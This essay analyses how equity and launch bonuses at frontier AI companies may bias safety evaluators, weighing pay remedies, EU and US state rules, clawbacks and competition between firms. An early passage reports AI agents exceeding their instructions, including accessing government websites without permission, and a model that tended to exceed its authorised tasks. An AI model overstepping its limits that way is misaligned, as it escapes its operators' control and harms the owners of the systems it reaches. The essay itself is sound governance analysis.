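OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop a release even when its staff hold a lot of equity. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing and that the launch was only days or weeks away. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, so it had obvious commercial value. Nobody has reported how many shares the researchers held, but given OpenAI's average award, most of them probably held a lot.

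However, the decision cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because customers had plenty of other new products to buy while they waited. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and that more models would come out soon.

Releasing the model could also have hurt the business. Siasat's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the previous week, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, accessed government websites without permission. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. GPT-6.1 Astra also tended to exceed its authorised tasks, so an employee who cared only about the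 share price could reasonably have voted to shelve it.

A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that mainly endangered other people. Evaluators' financial interests would then clearly favour release, and there might be no similar political crisis to push the company against it.

The pause in training is also some evidence against the prediction that staff would revolt. Neither Siasat nor Curi reports that staff resigned or protested over it. But OpenAI was still selling its existing models, and a pause of a few weeks doesn't threaten careers the way a two-year pause would.

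Almost nothing is known about how the cancellation affected pay. Zeff, Rai, Siasat and Israel National News mention no lost bonus, delayed vesting or postponed share sale. OpenAI is private, so any fall in its value would appear only in a later funding round or share sale, combined with the effects of everything else that had happened since. Some staff had sold shares in August, so they had less to lose in September. To show whether its pay terms had discouraged the decision, OpenAI would have to disclose whether missing the October date changed anyone's bonus or performance review.

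### What individual sacrifices can show

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He had been there for four months, and his equity would have started to vest after six, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. If his award vested evenly over four years, he would have received an eighth of it by staying two more months. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

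Coxon gave up money to speak, which suggests that he meant what he said, and he has no remaining stake in Anthropic to bias him. An evaluator who stays at the company cannot easily have both kinds of credibility, because a warning can cost its author money only if the author has a stake in the company. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could benefit if customers left Anthropic. But his warning covered the whole industry, so it did little to promote OpenAI.

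Giving up equity is evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that any particular release was unsafe. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what competitive pressure would lead to later. Curi reports that several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic, so the prospect of losing money did not silence everyone.

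Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms allowed it to cancel a departing employee's vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never used them to take anyone's equity. OpenAI dropped the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

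Terms like these undermine the purpose of vesting. They also make silence hard to interpret, because someone who left OpenAI quietly in 2023 may have had no concerns or may have been protecting their savings.

Habryka, in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, alleges that Anthropic offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. He based this on private information that he could not share. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, but said that it had never tied them to vested equity and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

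Staff who stay and keep their shares may have reasons other than money. In a comment on *safety researchers should take public stance*, a researcher at an AI company points out that they may simply disagree with the critics. They may also think they can do more good from inside. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month, according to TIME. He evidently still thought working at a frontier company was worthwhile.

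These cases came to light because someone spoke up, so they can't be used to estimate how many evaluators noticed a problem, thought about their shares and kept quiet. A company could learn more by asking its evaluators to rate the same models independently and comparing their ratings with the size of their holdings. At Anthropic, this would largely mean comparing early recruits with later ones. Early recruits may differ in other ways, such as having more faith in the company, but a large gap between the groups' ratings would still be a useful warning.

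### Making pay neutral to delay

Pay is neutral to delay if an employee is equally well off whether the model comes out on time or late. A company can fairly easily make a bonus neutral to delay by raising it to make up for the wait. For example, a manager who discounts future pay by 10% a year would need about $204,800 in three months to be as well off as with $200,000 today. To make the bonus neutral to cancellation as well, the company has to pay it on a fixed date for work it has already judged, whatever happens to the model.

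Equity is harder because its value depends on investors. The main remedies differ in how well they protect staff and who pays for them.

| Remedy | Effect of a delay on the employee | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in place of shares | None | The company needs more cash; the employee gives up possible growth |
| Fixed fee and a ban on owning shares | None | The company pays the fee; the holder gives up possible growth |
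| Exchanging company shares for a diversified fund | Very small | The employee gives up possible growth and may owe tax |
| Vesting that continues through a pause | Instalments arrive on time but may be worth less | Other shareholders, while the employee still bears any fall in the price |
| Guaranteed share purchases | None, up to the agreed limit | The remaining shareholders |

Anthropic already pays fixed fees to the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, plus $25,000 for the chair, according to Financial Express. Their pay cannot depend on Anthropic's profits or actions, and they may not buy or hold its shares. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that there are five trustees, so their fees total about $2 million a year, which is a small sum for Anthropic.

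The arrangement is a good model for evaluators' pay, but it has a limited effect on releases. The trustees can elect and remove most of the board, but the directors they elect receive shares, and the trustees themselves normally learn of a release decision only afterwards. The founders and employees, who have far more money at stake, can together overrule the trust, according to thezvi. A trustee might also avoid a fight to keep a $400,000 fee, a milder form of the problem that the ban on shares removes.

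If an evaluator exchanges $6 million of company shares for a diversified fund that has 2% of its money in the company, a 10% fall in the company's share price costs them $12,000 instead of $600,000. A fund that held only AI companies would protect them if customers moved to a rival, but it would still give them a reason to oppose an industry-wide slowdown. Staff at a private company may be unable to make this exchange unless the company arranges a sale.

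For the rest of the workforce, *Employee Incentives* recommends giving early notice of a pause, planning people's new roles in advance and, if necessary, offering years of paid leave. One suggestion is an internal prediction market, in which staff bet on whether a pause will happen. Keeping researchers employed also lets their equity keep vesting. The company would have to pay for all this while its growth slowed. A commenter doubts that retaining researchers would hold back rivals for long, because new people would learn the same skills.

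*some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab* recommends telling every new employee that the company plans to pause one day, and that their equity "might tank" when it does. The company would lose some recruits but little else, and people who joined anyway would have less reason to feel cheated, though they would still lose money on their equity if its value fell.

A company could protect evaluators from a fall in its share price by promising to buy their shares at the price just before it announces a delay. If 100 evaluators held $6 million each, the company would spend $600 million, which would be $60 million more than the shares were worth if the price had fallen by 10%. The same promise to 4,000 employees with equal holdings would require $24 billion, just when a delay was holding back sales.

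If the guarantee also covered a fall in the share price after an accident, it would work like an option, letting staff keep the gains from a risky release without bearing the losses. If it covered only delays, it could reward needless ones. Suppose the share price falls from $100 to $80 for reasons unrelated to the release, and the guarantee still pays $100 a share if the company delays. An evaluator with 60,000 shares could then make an extra $1.2 million by finding a reason to delay.

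A company can avoid rewarding delay by buying shares from staff on fixed dates at a price set in advance, whether or not a release is late. Anthropic's 2025 buyback came close to this by accident. Anthropic paid the share price from a funding round in March, The Decoder reports, so delaying a model between the round and the sale would not have changed what staff received. But the buyback was a single offer, and staff could not have counted on another.

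A company could afford to pay a few hundred evaluators and advisers in cash and arrange an early sale of their existing shares, which would remove most of their conflict of interest. Doing the same for the people at the top would be too expensive. For example, buying out Anthropic's seven co-founders at the IPO price would have cost about $140 billion, more than all the cash and short-term investments the company held in June.

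## Who could require safer pay terms, and can one company adopt them alone?

A company's board could decide at its next meeting to pay its evaluators in cash or abolish launch bonuses. Outsiders could press for these changes, but the main laws on frontier AI do not set pay terms for the staff who build and assess models. The closest thing to an official standard is one line in a voluntary European code.

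### Measure 8.3 of the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

In Measure 8.3, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture and ensuring that the people responsible for managing risk take a balanced approach to it. The code gives seven examples of possible signs of such a culture. One is that signatories set incentives, and give enough independence to staff who assess and reduce risk, to "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking and encourage an unbiased assessment" of the risks.

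This wording leaves companies a lot of freedom. It does not mention bonuses or shares, and a promotion could also count as an incentive. It concerns staff who work on risk, so it may not cover a product manager with a launch bonus. A company could also point to other examples on the list, such as an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, lists proper incentives for risk staff among the code's requirements. That reading fits the purpose of the measure, but the code presents incentives only as an example.

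Measure 8.1 may do more to separate risk assessment from launch targets. A large company can satisfy it by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development, though that executive could still own shares. Companies following the measure also define who is responsible for each part of risk management, much as UK banks must for their senior managers.

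The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains both measures. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign and said the code restricted innovation. Meta still has to comply with the Act by other means. Kodama and Chen cite official guidelines under which a company that has not signed might compare its own measures with the code's, and might receive more requests for information.

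Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks and have models withdrawn from the market. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). But its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

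A company with €50 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion, but a launch bonus alone would probably not prove that it failed to manage systemic risk. Officials are more likely to influence pay by asking how a company rewards its evaluators. Staff could prompt that question through the confidential reporting tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Nobody has reported that the office has asked a company about pay.

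### What companies have written

No frontier AI company is known to have published a safety framework that sets terms for staff pay. Anthropic's policy addresses financial interests, but only those of external reviewers.

Companies might write very little about pay in their frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which they can copy, repeats the code's line on incentives almost word for word and adds no terms for bonuses, deferral or shares. It is much more specific about whistleblowing, with monthly updates for anyone who raises a concern. METR does not present the example as its recommendation, so the omission doesn't mean that METR considers pay unimportant.

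Companies may have told regulators more than they have told the public. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks but need to publish only summaries, and only when those summaries help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

A useful commitment could be as short as "Nobody who tests or approves a model will receive a bonus that depends on its release." Publishing that sentence in a safety framework would make it legally enforceable in some American states.

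### Three state laws

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the law contains no rules on staff pay. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised not to pay evaluators launch bonuses and the company paid them anyway, the state's attorney general could sue. The company could still drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. These rules can make such a promise more credible, but they also give company lawyers a reason to advise against making it.

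The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and places no duties on developers concerning staff pay. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will carry out the law. That department also supervises banks, so its officials may be more familiar with rules on bonuses than most technology regulators.

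Illinois regulates the pay of outside auditors. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The evaluators whose work the auditor checks can still own millions of dollars in company shares. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Act, mentions no rule on staff pay. But the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and could choose to examine bonuses as part of this.

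The laws offer some protection for an evaluator's pay. In California, a company may not retaliate against risk staff for telling a manager or the authorities about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Cutting an evaluator's bonus for such a warning would probably count as retaliation. Once the evaluator shows that the warning contributed to the cut, the company must prove it would have made the cut anyway. But if a warning delays a release and the whole team misses its launch bonus, the company has not singled anyone out. The law also does not compensate the evaluator for a fall in the share price.

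### Why the US clawback rule misses unsafe releases

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must already have a clawback policy. Congress ordered this after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the detailed rule in 2022. If a company has to correct a material error in its accounts, it must recover any extra incentive pay that its executives received because of the error during the previous three financial years, even if they did nothing wrong.

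Suppose an executive earns a $2 million bonus because revenue reached $10 billion. The company later finds that revenue was only $9 billion, which would have earned a $1.5 million bonus, so it must recover the $500,000 difference. Now suppose the $10 billion was correct, but part of it came from a model that did $5 billion of harm to outsiders. The rule does not require the executive to repay anything, because the accounts were accurate.

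The rule exists to protect investors from false figures, which also limits whose pay it covers and what kind. It applies only to executive officers, so most evaluators and engineers fall outside it, and only to pay that depends on a financial measure, such as revenue or the share price. Equity that vests because someone stays at the company does not count, even though its value depends on the share price. Most of the equity that Anthropic has disclosed for its executives appears to be of this kind, so the company might recover little from them under the rule, even after an accounting error.

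Companies may adopt clawback policies broader than the federal rule requires, subject to employment law. A board could make concealing a failed safety test a ground for clawback without waiting for the regulator. OpenAI, which is still private, could do the same, although the federal rule does not apply to it.

### Who has power over pay

| Party | What it could do | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
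| Regulators | Impose the same terms on every company they cover | They may need new legislation |
| Board and its pay committee | Set executives' pay and approve plans for other staff | Directors may own shares and want to keep staff |
| Controlling trust, foundation or founder | Replace directors who refuse to act | It may prefer growth, or hesitate to intervene |
| Investors | Vote against directors, or attach conditions to new funding | Their own returns depend on growth |
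| Insurers | Charge more, or refuse cover, unless pay terms change | They have no power over risks they do not insure |
| Staff | Negotiate their own terms, or threaten to leave | Many want more money, sooner |

Boards have the most direct power to require safer pay terms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board, so it could favor directors who support safer pay. OpenAI's non-profit foundation has a similar power to appoint and remove directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot force a change he opposes.

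Investors in a private company have the most influence just before they provide money. Shareholders of a company listed in the United States vote on executives' pay, but the vote does not bind the board or cover ordinary engineers' bonuses. Insurers have even less influence over the worst risks. According to International Business Times, Anthropic warned in its IPO filing of a catastrophic incident that insurance might not cover.

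Staff could change some terms without help from these groups. An evaluator with several job offers could ask for a bonus paid on a fixed date, whether or not the model comes out. This would cost the company little and would probably be easier to obtain than a rule for the whole workforce. But if the company gave such terms only to staff who asked, everyone else's incentives would stay the same.

### Two companies competing for the same staff

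The usual objection to a company acting alone is that its staff will leave for a rival with more attractive terms. Suppose companies A and B each employ 1,000 people who could work for either, and pay each of them an immediate bonus of $200,000 a year. If one company deferred these bonuses for four years and could reduce or cancel them after a reckless release, its expected accident costs would fall by $30 million a year, and those of the rest of society by $150 million.

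If only one company defers pay, 100 of its staff move to the other. Each move costs the first company $2 million and benefits the second by the same amount.

| | B pays at once | B defers |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays at once** | No change for either | A gains $200 million; B loses $170 million |
| **A defers** | A loses $170 million; B gains $200 million | Each gains $30 million |

Company A earns more by paying bonuses immediately, whatever company B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore keep paying immediately, although both would be better off if they both deferred the bonuses. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A common rule requiring both companies to defer would solve it.

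A could also act alone and raise its bonuses. Under the earlier assumptions, staff would accept $293,000 in four years instead of $200,000 now, which would cost the company an extra $41,000 per person today. A would spend $41 million to save $30 million, so it would lose $11 million while the rest of society gained $150 million. Shareholders might object, but a board with a public mission could reasonably accept that loss, which is tiny compared with the roughly $6 billion of stock-based pay that OpenAI's staff received in 2025.

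Doing the same with equity would be much more expensive. If OpenAI made 4,000 people hold an average annual award of $1.5 million for four years after it vested, compensating them at the same rates would cost about $1.2 billion a year. Limiting the requirement to the 300 people with the most influence over releases would reduce this to about $92 million, assuming they received average awards. Senior staff probably receive more, so the cost would be higher.

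People who care about safety might accept less pay. If 300 of A's 1,000 staff were content to wait for the original $200,000, the extra pay would cost only $28.7 million, and A would gain $1.3 million overall. But A would have difficulty identifying them, because anyone who admitted to being content would get a smaller bonus than their colleagues. A's reputation might still attract such people, and an investor told Curi that safety helps to keep the best researchers.

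The same sorting could make B more dangerous. If the staff who leave A for B are those most eager to release quickly, A becomes more careful partly because they now work at B. The public then gains less than the $150 million in the example, and could even lose if B's models are more capable.

Ending launch bonuses is a much easier change for a company to make alone. Suppose staff have an 80% chance of earning a $200,000 launch bonus, which makes it worth $160,000 on average. The company could instead pay everyone $160,000 on the same date, for work it has already judged, whether or not the model comes out. This would cost the same on average, and anyone who dislikes risk would prefer it. A few people who are sure of meeting the deadline would lose money, but the company would have little reason to fear that many staff would leave. It might worry that work would slow down without the deadline,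 but that concern is separate from competition for staff.

### What a common rule would have to cover

Companies could easily avoid a rule that applied only to bonuses by raising salaries, as European banks did under the bonus cap, or by giving more equity. An effective rule would have to cover any reward that depends on a release, including promotions and special share awards, though a regulator would struggle to prove why someone was promoted.

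A regulator would also have to decide which companies a pay rule covers. The three state laws place their strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the rule used the same threshold, a new company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would be exempt and could recruit researchers from larger rivals by offering immediate bonuses. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would close this gap better. Companies outside the regulator's jurisdiction could still recruit this way, so the rule would work best if several governments adopted it.

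A new employer can also undermine deferral by replacing whatever pay a recruit forfeits by leaving. A common rule could require the new employer to hold the replacement pay until the original payment date and cancel it if the old employer finds serious misconduct. The two companies would have to share evidence about the former employee, which neither may want to do.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

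Companies that compete for staff generally may not agree on what to pay them. Under American antitrust law, a plain agreement to fix wages, or not to hire each other's staff, is illegal even if it has benefits. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies end agreements not to approach each other's employees. EU competition law also restricts such agreements.

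If companies agreed only to defer bonuses, they could still compete on the amount, so the agreement would be less extreme than fixing a wage. But it would remove one way of competing for staff, and a court could treat it as an agreement on pay. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The companies would be taking a serious legal risk unless a government had clearly authorised the agreement.

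Companies have legally safer ways to reach similar pay terms than agreeing on them with each other. One company can adopt and publish its own policy, and others can independently decide to follow. METR could add optional pay terms to its example framework. American antitrust law also generally allows companies to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. A chief executive who says that competition prevents safer pay could therefore publicly ask lawmakers for a common rule and, in the meantime, replace the company's launch bonuses with fixed payments.
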